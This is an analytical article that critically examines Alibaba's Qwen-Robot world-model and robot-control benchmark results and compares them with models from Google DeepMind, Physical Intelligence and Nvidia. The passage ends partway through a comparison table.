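- A video generator with 20 billion parameters produces the compressed frames by flow matching, as Qwen-RobotManip does for movements, and keeps the first frame fixed.

Alibaba chose a large encoder because it already represents facts such as the rigidity of robot arms, which should stop the arms from bending in the video. That is plausible, but Alibaba reports no comparison with a smaller encoder.

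The training data has about 8.6 million video clips. About 30% are general video, and nearly all the rest show robots or human hands handling objects. Only about 200,000 clips cover driving and indoor navigation. Alibaba described all robots' actions in words to put them into one format. Each clip has a long caption of 50 to 100 words and a short one of 15 to 30, and training used both equally often.

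The model can also generate two to four matching camera views at once, according to Alibaba Cloud's blog post *Qwen-RobotWorld*. Another feature, Scene2Robot, replaces the person in a demonstration video with a robot. It needs a simulated video of the robot's movements as a guide.

### The scores

| Model | Access | EWMBench (max. 8) | DreamGen Bench (max. 6) | WorldModelBench (max. 10) | PBench (max. 1) |
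|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotWorld | See below | 4.60 | 4.952 | 8.99 | 0.804 |
| Veo 3 (Google DeepMind) | Closed | 3.49 | – | 9.25 | 0.827 |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | Closed | 3.22 | – | 9.27 | 0.778 |
| Kling 2.6 (Kuaishou) | Closed | 3.85 | – | 8.55 | 0.821 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Closed | 3.89 | – | 8.93 | 0.805 |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | Open | 3.29 | 4.129 | 8.94 | 0.802 |
| LVP | Open | 4.05 | 4.758 | 8.67 | 0.792 |
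| WoW | Open | 3.52 | 4.728 | 7.91 | 0.774 |
| GigaWorld | Open | 3.56 | 4.216 | 7.31 | 0.794 |
| LTX-2 (Lightricks) | Open | 3.01 | – | 7.61 | 0.796 |
| Vidar | Open | 3.30 | 3.341 | 7.01 | 0.768 |

Two closed models beat Qwen on WorldModelBench: Wan 2.6 by 0.28 points and Veo 3 by 0.26. Three beat it on PBench: Veo 3 by 0.023, Kling 2.6 by 0.017 and Sora 2 by 0.001. Alibaba tested no closed models on DreamGen Bench, so Qwen's "overall" first place there means only that it beat five open models.

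It is also unclear whether Qwen-RobotWorld is itself an open model. The title page of the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* links to no code or weights, and the report's Hugging Face page had no model linked just after the launch.

### EWMBench: following the real robot's path

*EWMBench* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten tasks from AgiBot-World, a large collection of real robot recordings. The tasks include taking toast from a toaster and restocking a freezer. The model generates a video from the opening image and the instruction, and software compares that video with the real recording. The total score is the sum of eight measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

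| Measure | What it checks | Qwen | LVP | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The scene and camera view stay stable | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.842 |
| HSD | The gripper stays near the real path | 0.566 | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| nDTW | The path has the right shape and order | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.275 | 0.161 |
| Dyn | Speed and acceleration match | 0.343 | 0.043 | 0.349 | 0.193 |
| Diversity | Generated videos differ from each other | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
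| BLEU | A caption of the video matches the instruction | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
| CLIP | Descriptions of the steps match | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| Logics | The video has no logical errors | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| **Total** | | **4.60** | **4.05** | **3.89** | **3.49** |

The first four measures are fixed calculations. For HSD, the software finds the point on either path that is farthest from the other path. If that distance is d, the score is 1/d. Alibaba stresses that Qwen's HSD score is 33% higher than LVP's, which corresponds to a distance about 25% shorter. For the last three measures, an AI model describes the video and looks for errors. Hu and colleagues also had people rank four models' videos, and the human ranking was closer to EWMBench's than to that of VBench, a general video benchmark.

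Qwen's advantage is in movement. The three path and speed measures account for 1.01 points of its 1.11-point lead over Veo 3. Veo 3 and Sora 2 both score slightly higher than Qwen on BLEU and CLIP.

Qwen also had an advantage because its training data includes AgiBot-World. Alibaba doesn't say whether it excluded the recordings used in the test. Even if it did, Qwen was trained on video of this type of robot at work, while general video generators were probably trained on much less of it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, adapting an older LTX model to robot scenes raised its score from 2.97 to 4.55, a gain nearly three times Qwen's lead over LVP.

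First place also depends on which rivals Alibaba included. Hu and colleagues had already reported a score of 4.70, above Qwen's 4.60, for EnerVerse, a video model adapted to robot scenes. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since Hu and colleagues used 100 recordings from ten tasks and Alibaba describes 21 samples from seven. But Alibaba took its Cosmos score from the same published table that lists EnerVerse, so it had no obvious reason to include one and omit the other.

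### DreamGen Bench: new objects, actions and places

In *DreamGen*, an Nvidia-led team (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) designed DreamGen Bench to test how well a video model adapts to a particular robot. Alibaba's report cites this paper but credits the benchmark to Zhou and others. Alibaba used the part of the benchmark with GR1, a humanoid robot made by Fourier. That part has 50 starting images with new objects, 47 with new actions and 30 with new surroundings.

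Each group gets two scores from 0 to 1. For instruction following, Qwen2.5-VL decides whether the robot in the video completes the task. The physics score is the average of a grade from Qwen2.5-VL and one from VideoCon-Physics, a model trained to judge whether videos obey physical laws. The six scores add up to the total. Grouping them by type shows where Qwen's lead comes from:

| Model | Instructions (max. 3) | Physics (max. 3) | Total |
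|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotWorld | 2.503 | 2.449 | 4.952 |
| LVP | 2.490 | 2.268 | 4.758 |
| WoW | 2.371 | 2.357 | 4.728 |
| GigaWorld | 2.669 | 1.547 | 4.216 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned | 1.996 | 2.133 | 4.129 |
| Vidar | 2.024 | 1.317 | 3.341 |

GigaWorld scores highest on following instructions, where Qwen and LVP are nearly tied. Almost all of Qwen's 0.194-point lead over LVP comes from physics, where the judging models are least reliable. Jang and colleagues found that the average correlation between automatic and human instruction grades was above 0.9, but they warn that the judging models sometimes hallucinate, especially about physics.

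The lead is also small for a test of this size. If Alibaba made one video per starting image and the videos are independent, the difference between two models' instruction totals has a standard error of about 0.15. Uncertainty in the physics scores would add to that.

The judge is also a concern, because Qwen2.5-VL is Qwen-RobotWorld's encoder and wrote the captions for its general training videos. A video that matches the encoder's interpretation of an instruction may score higher when the same model grades it. Any bias is probably modest, because Nvidia's researchers, not Alibaba, chose this judge, and it gave GigaWorld higher instruction scores than Qwen. Alibaba could have checked for bias by also using GPT-4o as a judge, as Jang and colleagues did, but it published only one set of grades.

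Fine-tuning matters far more. According to GPT-4o, Wan 2.1 followed none of the instructions involving new objects before fine-tuning on GR1 recordings, and 72% afterwards. *GigaWorld-0* (2025) describes fine-tuning every model for 200 steps before this test. Alibaba labels its Cosmos entry as fine-tuned, but doesn't explain how it prepared Qwen or the other rivals.

### WorldModelBench: obeying physical laws

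Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, grade videos for 350 prompts. Robotics is one of seven subject areas, alongside others such as driving, nature and animation. Each video can earn 10 points:

- Up to 3 for following the instruction. A video gets 0 if the subject is missing or doesn't move, 1 for the wrong action, 2 for an unfinished one and 3 for a complete one.
- Up to 5 for physics, with one point for each law it obeys. Objects must not move without a force, deform, pass through each other or float, and liquids must flow naturally.
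- Up to 2 for common sense, with one point for clear frames and one for smooth motion.

Qwen's score of 8.99 is the sum of 2.33 for instructions, 4.94 for physics and 1.72 for common sense. Its physics score is the second highest, after Kling's perfect 5.00. But Kling has the lowest instruction score, 1.59, and a video in which little happens has few chances to break a physical law. Every model in Alibaba's table scores at least 0.98 for unforced motion, liquids and gravity. The models differ much only on deformation and on objects passing through each other.

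Li and colleagues trained a small AI judge on about 67,000 human labels they had collected. Alibaba doesn't mention human graders, so it presumably used this judge. On average, the judge scored models 4.1% higher than people did, and it ranked some close rivals in a different order. For example, people gave the open version of the video model Mochi 7.62 and OpenSoraPlan 7.61, while the judge gave them 7.91 and 8.04. An error of that size could easily reverse Qwen's 0.05-point lead over Cosmos.

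*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), published in October, reports newer scores:

| Model | WorldModelBench |
|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 8.13 ± 0.13 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with the paper's new add-on | 8.83 ± 0.04 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion parameters | 8.12 ± 0.14 |
| Wan 2.2, 14-billion-parameter version | 8.28 ± 0.02 |
| The same Wan model with the add-on | 8.43 ± 0.05 |

(The add-on gives the video generator a separate forecast of how the scene will change.)

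Qwen's 8.99 is higher than all five, but the two sets of results may not use the same scale. Alibaba reported 8.94 for a Cosmos model without specifying which one, about 0.8 points more than either unmodified Cosmos model scored in the October paper. Alibaba may have tested a larger version, or its procedure may have produced higher scores for every model, including its own. The October paper also lists 9.10 for an early version of Kling, taken from the benchmark's leaderboard.

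### PBench: scores close to those of real video

PBench, from Nvidia, averages two scores. For the domain score, Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about what happens in the video, covering six areas that include robots, driving and physics. The quality score averages eight fixed measures from VBench, such as sharpness and smoothness. Qwen-RobotWorld's result is

(0.857 + 0.751) / 2 = 0.804

Qwen has the third-best domain score, behind Veo 3 and Kling 2.6. It scores lowest of all eleven models on visual appeal, one of the eight quality measures. Alibaba attributes this to the model's lower video resolution and argues that robots don't need higher resolution. Robots clearly have little use for attractive video, but Alibaba gives no experiment to support its argument about resolution.

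There is better reason to doubt the quality score itself. In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026), standard video-quality scores correlated poorly with human judgments of robot videos. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between VBench's ranking of models and their own physics ranking. Hu and colleagues show clips in which the camera drifts but VBench still scores background stability at about 0.9.

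The best models also have little room to improve on this kind of test. *PAI-Bench* (2025) describes a closely related test with the same two halves, on which real videos scored 83.9 out of 100 and Veo 3 scored 82.2. One open model, HunyuanVideo-I2V, matched the real videos on quality. On this kind of scale, Qwen's 0.2-point lead over Cosmos and 0.1-point deficit to Sora 2 amount to ties.

A much smaller model may already be ahead of Qwen-RobotWorld. *Kairos* (June 2026) reports 82.57 on PAI-Bench for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with Qwen's 80.4 on PBench. The two tests aren't identical, but Veo 3's scores on them differ by only half a point.

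### Which Cosmos and which Veo?

Alibaba's EWMBench score for Cosmos dates from May 2025. All eight measures are identical to those Hu and colleagues published that month for Cosmos-7B, a first-generation model. Qwen's 1.31-point lead is therefore over a model that was about 17 months old when Qwen's model launched. The two scores also come from different sets of recordings.

For the other three benchmarks, Alibaba cites the original Cosmos paper and doesn't specify a version. It names Cosmos2.5-14B only in a side-by-side comparison of videos for four tasks on a Unitree humanoid. Alibaba judges its own videos better but gives no scores. It also claims strong results on scenes from RoboTwin-IF, its own instruction-following test, but again shows only sample frames.

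Newer versions of both main rivals existed by then. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), published in April, tested Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Veo 3.1, while Alibaba's tables contain Veo 3. Nvidia published Cosmos 3 in June, shortly before Alibaba's launch, so Alibaba can hardly be blamed for leaving it out. (Cosmos-Policy, which controls robots, is a separate Nvidia model.)

Alibaba's results therefore don't show whether Qwen beats the best models that Nvidia and Google had in June 2026. Against the versions Alibaba tested, Qwen clearly wins on EWMBench, but on the two general tests it loses to Veo 3 and practically ties with Cosmos.

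### Do better videos make better robots?

Alibaba proposes three uses for Qwen-RobotWorld: making training data for robots, testing robot models without hardware, and planning a robot's actions. It tested none of them in its report. EWMBench and WorldModelBench don't cover any of them either, according to the comparison of world-model tests in *WorldArena* (2026).

Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence that generated video can help a real robot. They fine-tuned a video model on recordings of the robot, generated new videos with it, and used a second model to infer the robot's movements from those videos. They then trained the robot's controller on these movements and a few real demonstrations. The average success rate rose from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with a cheap SO-100 arm.

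They also checked whether DreamGen Bench scores predict these benefits. For each of eight video models, they trained a controller only on the model's generated videos and tested it in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better controllers. This is encouraging for Qwen, but four of the eight models had no fine-tuning and mostly scored near zero. Much of the correlation may reflect the gap between fine-tuned models and the rest, in which case it doesn't show that a lead of 0.194 points matters. The controllers in this check also never ran on a real robot.

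*Genie Envisioner* (2025), from the robot maker AgiBot, supports Alibaba's decision to train mainly on robot video. It tested controllers built on video models by having a real robot put a red cylinder into a paper cup. The controller succeeded in 81% of trials when its video model had trained on robot recordings, and in 15% without that training. The controller used the video model's internal representations and didn't need finished videos, so the result is weak evidence about scores for how videos look.

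The strongest evidence against relying on video scores comes from *RoboWM-Bench*. Its developers turned generated videos into robot movements and ran them in a simulator, with ten starting scenes for each task. Averaged over eight tasks with a robot arm, the success rates were:

| Video model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 10% |
| Wan 2.6 | 22.5% |
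| Cosmos-Predict2.5, fine-tuned on 50 recordings per task | 48.8% |

The same videos almost all had PAI-Bench domain scores near the maximum. In some, an object rose when the fingers merely touched it, which looks fine at a glance but fails when a robot tries it. Converting the videos into robot movements wasn't the main problem, since the conversion reproduced 95.7% of successful real recordings.

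The order of the models depends on the test. Wan 2.6, Veo and Cosmos rank in the same order here as in Alibaba's WorldModelBench results, but on PBench Wan 2.6 ranks last of the three. PBench is clearly not a reliable guide, but three models, some of them in different versions, are too few to establish that WorldModelBench is a better one.

Videos of human hands worked much better than videos of robots. Wan 2.6's videos of a hand putting an object in a drawer led to success in 80% of trials, while its videos of a robot arm doing the same kind of task never did. *RoboWM-Bench* suggests that this is because video models see far more people than robots in training. Qwen-RobotWorld's millions of robot clips should help with this weakness, but Alibaba has no score on *RoboWM-Bench*. Fine-tuning raised Cosmos's score from 5% to 48.8%, a much larger difference than any between the untuned models.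 For a company choosing a video model, having 50 recordings of its own task for fine-tuning may therefore matter more than the model's rank.

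## Results from Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia

Alibaba compared Qwen-RobotManip with Nvidia's newest robot-control model as of June 2026 and a Physical Intelligence model that was almost 14 months old. It did not include a Google DeepMind model. The choice of models probably depended mostly on access. Alibaba could download the Nvidia model and the older Physical Intelligence one, but Google DeepMind gives its robot-control models only to selected partners.

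| Company | Control models by June 2026 | New by December 2026 | Can outsiders run them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 1.5 and an On-Device version | Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 | Only selected partners and testers |
| Physical Intelligence | π0, π0.5, π0.6, π*0.6, π0.7 | No new model, but a paid-for or trial service may follow from its API beta | π0 and π0.5 are open; the latest models run on the company's servers, with a waitlist |
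| Nvidia | GR00T N1.5 to N1.7, Cosmos-Policy | GR00T 2 | GR00T N1.7 is open; Nvidia promised GR00T 2 for December |

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its API beta, which lets customers run its models over the internet. It has not announced a successor to π0.7.

### Google DeepMind: Gemini Robotics

"Gemini Robotics 2" is the name of a family of models and also of one model within it, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, points out. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the family on 30 July, six weeks after Alibaba's launch. It has three members:

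- Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a humanoid robot's whole body.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a more economical VLA that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind says it can adapt to a completely new embodiment with a few hours of data.
- Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). It interprets the scene, talks with people, plans tasks that last several minutes and can coordinate several robots.

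The hardware is very different from Alibaba's. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), the new VLA can control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, on a humanoid called Apollo 2. Alibaba tested Qwen-RobotManip on arms with simple grippers. Qwen-RobotManip's 80-number format has only 12 places for the joints of each hand, so it would need some of its spare places to describe Apollo 2's hand. A success rate for folding a towel with five fingers would be of little use in judging a model that folds it with two grippers.

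The two companies' research questions are more alike. Google DeepMind (2026) tested On-Device 2 in simulators and on real robots, varying the scene, the instruction and the required action. It also gave the model instructions for tasks outside its training data. Alibaba used LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin-IF to examine some of the same abilities. But Google DeepMind's main conclusion is that On-Device 2 is substantially better than an earlier Gemini model, which doesn't show how it compares with Qwen.

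RoboChallenge could provide a proper comparison without Google DeepMind releasing anything, since contestants keep their models on their own computers. The contest's demonstrations should be plenty for a model that needs only a few hours of data to learn a new robot. The main obstacle is that the contest's arms would not demonstrate control of a whole body or five-fingered hands.

The reasoning models are easier for outsiders to test because developers can use them through Google's API. The newest at the time of Alibaba's launch was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind (2026) released on 14 April. The company published success rates on four tasks, including reading instruments, and ER 1.6 beat the two other models in the comparison, Google's own ER 1.5 and its general model Gemini 3.0 Flash.

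*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) emphasizes speed as well as accuracy, since a robot has to time its decisions to events around it. The model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to four performance charts and one safety chart in the launch post.

No model in the Qwen-Robot suite does the same job as ER 2. The nearest equivalent is Qwen3.6-Plus, the planner in Alibaba's question-answering tests. Alibaba tested only its own planners, so its results don't compare the two companies' reasoning models. Someone with access to Qwen-RobotNav could compare the two planners fairly by rerunning HM-EQA with ER 2 in place of Qwen3.6-Plus and keeping the same navigation model, notebook and tools.

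### Physical Intelligence: what π0.5 was built to do

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 on 22 April 2025 as an extension of π0. Its main new ability was controlling a wheeled robot with arms well enough to clean a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen. The company calls this "open-world generalization".

In most of Alibaba's tests, researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations for a particular benchmark and then changed the scene, the instruction or the robot. The simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365 come closest to π0.5's original purpose, but no test in Alibaba's report used a real robot in an unfamiliar home. Qwen's leads therefore show that it was the better starting point for those benchmarks, but not which model would perform better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

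Physical Intelligence had also moved on considerably by June 2026:

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | π*0.6 | Learning from its own experience, to raise success rates and speed on real tasks |
| December 2025 | "Robot Olympics" | Fine-tuning of its latest model for a series of very difficult handling tasks |
| 3 March 2026 | Multi-Scale Embodied Memory | Short-term and long-term memory, for tasks longer than ten minutes |
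| 19 March 2026 | RL Token | Faster precise work after a few hours of data |
| 16 April 2026 | π0.7 | Broader generalization across robots, scenes and tasks |

π*0.6 and RL Token use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, while Qwen-RobotManip learns from demonstrations. The benchmarks in Alibaba's report do not directly reward speed, so a model that worked twice as fast would score no higher unless it also succeeded more often.

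### Laundry and parcels

Commercial work provides the clearest evidence of progress after π0.5. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that Physical Intelligence ran with Weave Robotics at Sea Breeze Cleaners. Using π0.6, the robot worked without human help 92% of the time. In a warehouse, the model packaged 165 items an hour.

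At 92% autonomy, a person would be helping for about five minutes in every hour. The figure doesn't measure how many shirts the robot folded badly, so it isn't a success rate. The packing rate of 165 items an hour is one about every 22 seconds, which is hard to judge without the rate of a person packing the same items. These trials have the advantage of using real customers' laundry and orders, so nobody designed the tasks to suit the model.

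Physical Intelligence reports that π0.6 was significantly more autonomous than π0.5 at the laundry work. It also compared two versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for the job, one whose pretraining included Weave's data and one whose pretraining did not. Including the data cut the number of human interventions per full load of laundry by 50% and the number of times the robot missed at least two grasps in a row by 42%.

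A customer that works closely with Physical Intelligence may get a model whose pretraining includes data from the customer's own robots. On a benchmark, every model normally gets the same demonstrations, and only for fine-tuning. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results may underestimate the performance that customer would get.

### π0.7

*π0.7* (2026), a paper by Physical Intelligence and 87 other authors, reports tests on several kinds of robot, with tasks that require speed and dexterity, following instructions, or combining familiar skills in new ways. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the new combinations as early signs of "compositional generalization", the ability to recombine skills much as a language model recombines pieces of text. RoboCasa365's composite-unseen tasks test the same ability, but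 Alibaba's report gives no score for π0.7 on them.

π0.7 and Qwen-RobotManip are similar in size. π0.7 combines Google's open Gemma3 model, which has 4 billion parameters, with an 860-million-parameter network that produces movements. Qwen-RobotManip's backbone also has about 4 billion parameters.

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on data from many robots, human data and recordings of robots controlled by other models. It found that simply merging these sources gave poor results, which is similar to Alibaba's argument about alignment. It therefore added context to the prompt beyond a short description of the task. Alibaba mainly changed how it represents movements, although it also adds the robot's name and other details to the instruction.

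Nobody has compared the two solutions on the same data. Each company found that its own worked, which is evidence for dealing with mismatched data but not for choosing one method over the other.

### What the comparison with π0.5 means

π0.5, which the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes as open-source, is a sensible baseline because other laboratories had already tested it widely and Alibaba could fine-tune it on new benchmarks. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 two months before Alibaba launched Qwen-Robot, but did not open the API beta that lets customers fine-tune its latest models until four months after the launch.

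Alibaba therefore had a good reason not to test π0.7. But π0.5 is Physical Intelligence's open model from April 2025, so a 19-point lead over it on RoboCasa365 does not show that Alibaba had overtaken Physical Intelligence by June 2026.

π0.5 came less than six months after π0 and gives a rough idea of how much a new generation can improve. In Alibaba's tables, it raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 53.6 to 84.4, cutting failures by two thirds. Another improvement of that proportion would bring the score to about 95, above Qwen's 91.4. But π0.5 gained only 1.9 points over π0 on RoboCasa365 and 3.5 on EBench, where Qwen leads π0.5 by more than 18 points. If later generations improved at a similar rate, Qwen would lose its lead on LIBERO-Plus far more easily than its leads on the other two benchmarks.

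This comparison is only a guide. The scores for π0 and π0.5 probably come from different sources, so some of the LIBERO-Plus gain may be due to differences in fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence may also have concentrated on abilities that none of these tests measure.

In the real-robot comparison, Alibaba ran Qwen-RobotManip on a remote server connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. It hid the delay with real-time chunking, a Physical Intelligence method in which the model prepares the next sequence of movements while the robot carries out the current one. Alibaba does not specify whether π0.5 and StarVLA also used this method. If they didn't, pauses between sequences could have caused some of their failures, especially on delicate tasks.

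The API beta now makes a better test possible, because customers can upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on Physical Intelligence's servers. An outside laboratory with access could fine-tune the newest π model on LIBERO's original demonstrations and run it on LIBERO-Plus, provided that the service accepts simulated robots and the terms allow publication. Internet delays need not affect the score, because the simulator can wait for each reply.

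### Nvidia: GR00T N1.7

Alibaba did test Nvidia's newest model, GR00T N1.7. Nvidia (2026) released it in early access on 17 April, with a licence for commercial use. It has 3 billion parameters, and anyone can download the weights.

Nvidia says in *Develop Humanoid Robot Policies End-to-End with NVIDIA Isaac GR00T* that the model's image-and-text backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, uses the architecture of Qwen3-VL, the Alibaba model on which Qwen-RobotNav is built. Nvidia pretrained its model on roughly 40,000 hours of data, with about 32,000 from real demonstrations and first-person human video and about 8,000 from simulators. Alibaba advertises a similar amount for Qwen-RobotManip, 38,100 hours.

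Yet Qwen beat GR00T N1.7 by a wide margin in Alibaba's tests on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand and RoboTwin-IF.

Nvidia's own figures can't confirm or contradict this, because they come from other tests:

| Test | GR00T N1.7's gain over N1.6 |
|---|---|
| DROID-F0 | 10% |
| DROID-F6 | 61% |
| SimplerEnv Bridge | 5% |
| SimplerEnv Fractal | 2% |

Nvidia gives these gains without the underlying scores, and it is unclear whether they are percentage points or relative increases. The difference is large for DROID-F6. If the baseline were 20%, a relative gain of 61% would give 32%, while a gain of 61 points would give 81%. Alibaba's report gives no Qwen score on any of the four, although the pretraining data included DROID, Bridge and Fractal.

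RoboCasa365 would have been a better benchmark for comparing Alibaba's model with GR00T N1.7. N1.7 might have done well there because its pretraining included simulated data from RoboCasa, the kitchen simulator behind the benchmark. But Alibaba's RoboCasa365 table includes only the older N1.5 and N1.6. Alibaba ran N1.7 on two tests, both of which use RoboTwin's two-armed robot, while Nvidia describes N1.7 as a model for humanoids.

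### Could fine-tuning explain the gap?

Nvidia's guide includes a complete fine-tuning example in which a simulated humanoid learns to move an apple to a plate. The example uses 400 demonstrations and 20,000 training steps of 12 examples each, for a total of 240,000 examples for one task. The same amount of training spread evenly over RoboTwin's 50 tasks would provide 4,800 examples per task.

Alibaba does not publish its settings for GR00T, but in one experiment it fine-tuned its own model on RoboTwin for 80,000 steps. GR00T could easily have been undertrained if Alibaba gave it only the 20,000 steps in Nvidia's example, but that explanation is much weaker if GR00T also got 80,000.

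Alibaba may also have trained different parts of the model than Nvidia does in its example. Nvidia freezes the language model and trains the part that processes images, the part that produces movements and the connection between them. Freezing protects the model's knowledge of language but leaves less of the model free to adapt to a new robot. Whether Alibaba froze the language model could therefore affect the results on RoboTwin-IF, where the model must both understand a new sentence and carry it out.

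GR00T N1.7's scores on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand suggest a problem with movement. Its main weakness was that it failed more than half its trials in the plain scene. Apart from clutter, it handled changes to the scene about as well as π0.5. It kept 93% of its plain-scene success rate with a different background and 96% with different lighting, compared with 92% and 95% for π0.5. It did slightly worse than π0.5 with a different table height and clearly worse with clutter, where it kept 62% compared with π0.5's 79%.

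One would expect that pattern from a model that had not learned to control the arms properly. Poor fine-tuning could be the cause, but so could pretraining that suits humanoids better than this robot. Alibaba's procedure seems to have worked for π0.5, but it may not have suited GR00T.

Since GR00T N1.7 and RoboTwin are both public, an outside group could find out with fairly modest resources whether the model can score well above the 43.6% that Alibaba reports. It would fine-tune the model on the plain scenes using several training lengths, with the language model frozen and unfrozen. Nvidia recommends at least 100 complete trials for a representative success rate and 1,000 for a stronger estimate. At a success rate near 50%, the standard errors would be 5 and 1.6 points, small enough to detect such a gap.

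### Cosmos-Policy

Cosmos-Policy (January 2026) is a video model fine-tuned to control a robot. It appears in only one of Alibaba's tables, the one for LIBERO-Plus, where its total is 82.2. That is 9.2 points below Qwen's Context version and 2.2 below π0.5.

Most of Cosmos-Policy's deficit against the Context version comes from two changes. It scores 63.3 against 83.9 when the arm starts in a different pose, and 75.8 against 89.9 when the camera moves. With different lighting, it is only 2.1 points behind. It beats π0.5 by 3.7 points on blurred and noisy images. Learning from video seems to have helped it more with degraded images than with unfamiliar arm positions, but one benchmark is weak evidence for a general pattern.

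### GR00T 2

Nvidia took video-based control much further in GR00T 2, presented on 9 November 2026. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes it as a "world action model" built on Nvidia's Cosmos. Unlike an ordinary VLA, it also predicts what the cameras will see next. When it pushes a part into a slot, for example, it predicts both the arm's motion and what happens when the part touches the slot.

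The extra prediction lets Nvidia train on ordinary videos of people. Such videos contain no robot commands, but they do show what happens next. Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, gives the amounts of pretraining data:

| Source | GR00T 2, hours |
|---|---|
| First-person human video | About 403,000 |
| People using handheld grippers | 10,000 |
| Robots under remote control | 23,500 |

Nvidia used about 200 times as much human video as Alibaba, which had 1,933 hours before it made copies with robots drawn in. As Nvidia increased the amount of human video in a controlled experiment, its model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks, a kind of process score rather than a success rate, rose from 50% to 70%. The gain still suggests that it is worth using far more human video than Alibaba did.

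Nvidia then tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had not done before. Docca reports that the model completed 40 of them at least once without any demonstrations. According to Yi, the average success rate across the tasks was 40%. If every task had the same number of trials, the model's average success rate on the 40 tasks it completed was 50%. Completing a task at least once doesn't require a high success rate. A model that succeeds in one trial out of ten, on average, has about a 65% chance of completing a task at least once in ten trials.

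Nvidia's average success rate rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Qwen-RobotManip completed the whole task in only 24% of its trials on the ARX robot, after 20 to 50 demonstrations per task. But the two companies chose different tasks. Nvidia's five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, so its tasks were fairly short. Alibaba's tasks included folding a towel twice and putting two blocks in a drawer before closing it.

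Nvidia and Alibaba also tested whether a robot can learn from demonstrations by a person or a different robot. After watching only human demonstrations of the task, a robot controlled by GR00T 2 lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of trials. An arm called YAM assembled a toy truck in 60% of trials after demonstrations with a handheld gripper. Qwen's comparable figure is 55%, for the ARX robot using skills from another robot, the ALOHA. The percentages are close, but Nvidia's demonstrations came from people rather than another robot. Both target robots still needed some movement data of their own.

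On longer jobs, a separate reasoning model plans and checks the work while GR00T 2 carries out the movements. In this setup, the robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each. For 97 successes, the 95% Wilson interval is 92% to 99%, so the results are much more precise than those from Alibaba's five-trial and ten-trial tests. But they cover only three products, so they are weak evidence of how the system would do with a fourth.

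A faster version, Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds to predict a movement. Alibaba lists slow response as a limitation of Qwen-RobotManip, which is not suited to tasks that require split-second reactions.

### Nvidia's newer benchmark results

GR00T 2 and Qwen-RobotManip share one benchmark, RoboCasa365. Docca says GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on RoboCasa365, RoboLab, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces, but gives no scores. The RoboCasa365 ranking doesn't prove that GR00T 2 beats Qwen-RobotManip, which scored 35.9. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has 57.4 on that leaderboard and RLDX-1 has 36.0, so GR00T 2 could in principle be third with a score slightly below Qwen-RobotManip's. GR00T 2 could also score far higher.

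Nvidia's ranking covers only VLAs and world action models and excludes general-purpose AI models that can now also control robots. Yi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo takes to predict a movement. That delay may be acceptable for sorting objects on a table, but it is too long for catching an object that slips.

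Outsiders will be able to check GR00T 2 once they have its weights. Maldonado (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, that Nvidia planned to release them in December but had not announced a licence. At the start of December, Nvidia announced a set of open models and tools for fields including robotics, but it is unclear whether GR00T 2's weights were included.

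### The closest available comparisons

The table gives success rates in per cent. RoboChallenge ran the trials in the Physical Intelligence row, using a version of π0.5 that volunteers had fine-tuned. Alibaba produced both scores in the Nvidia row.

| Company | Newest control model in June 2026 | Models in Qwen's manipulation tables | Closest shared benchmark | Qwen's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
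| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | None | None | – | – |
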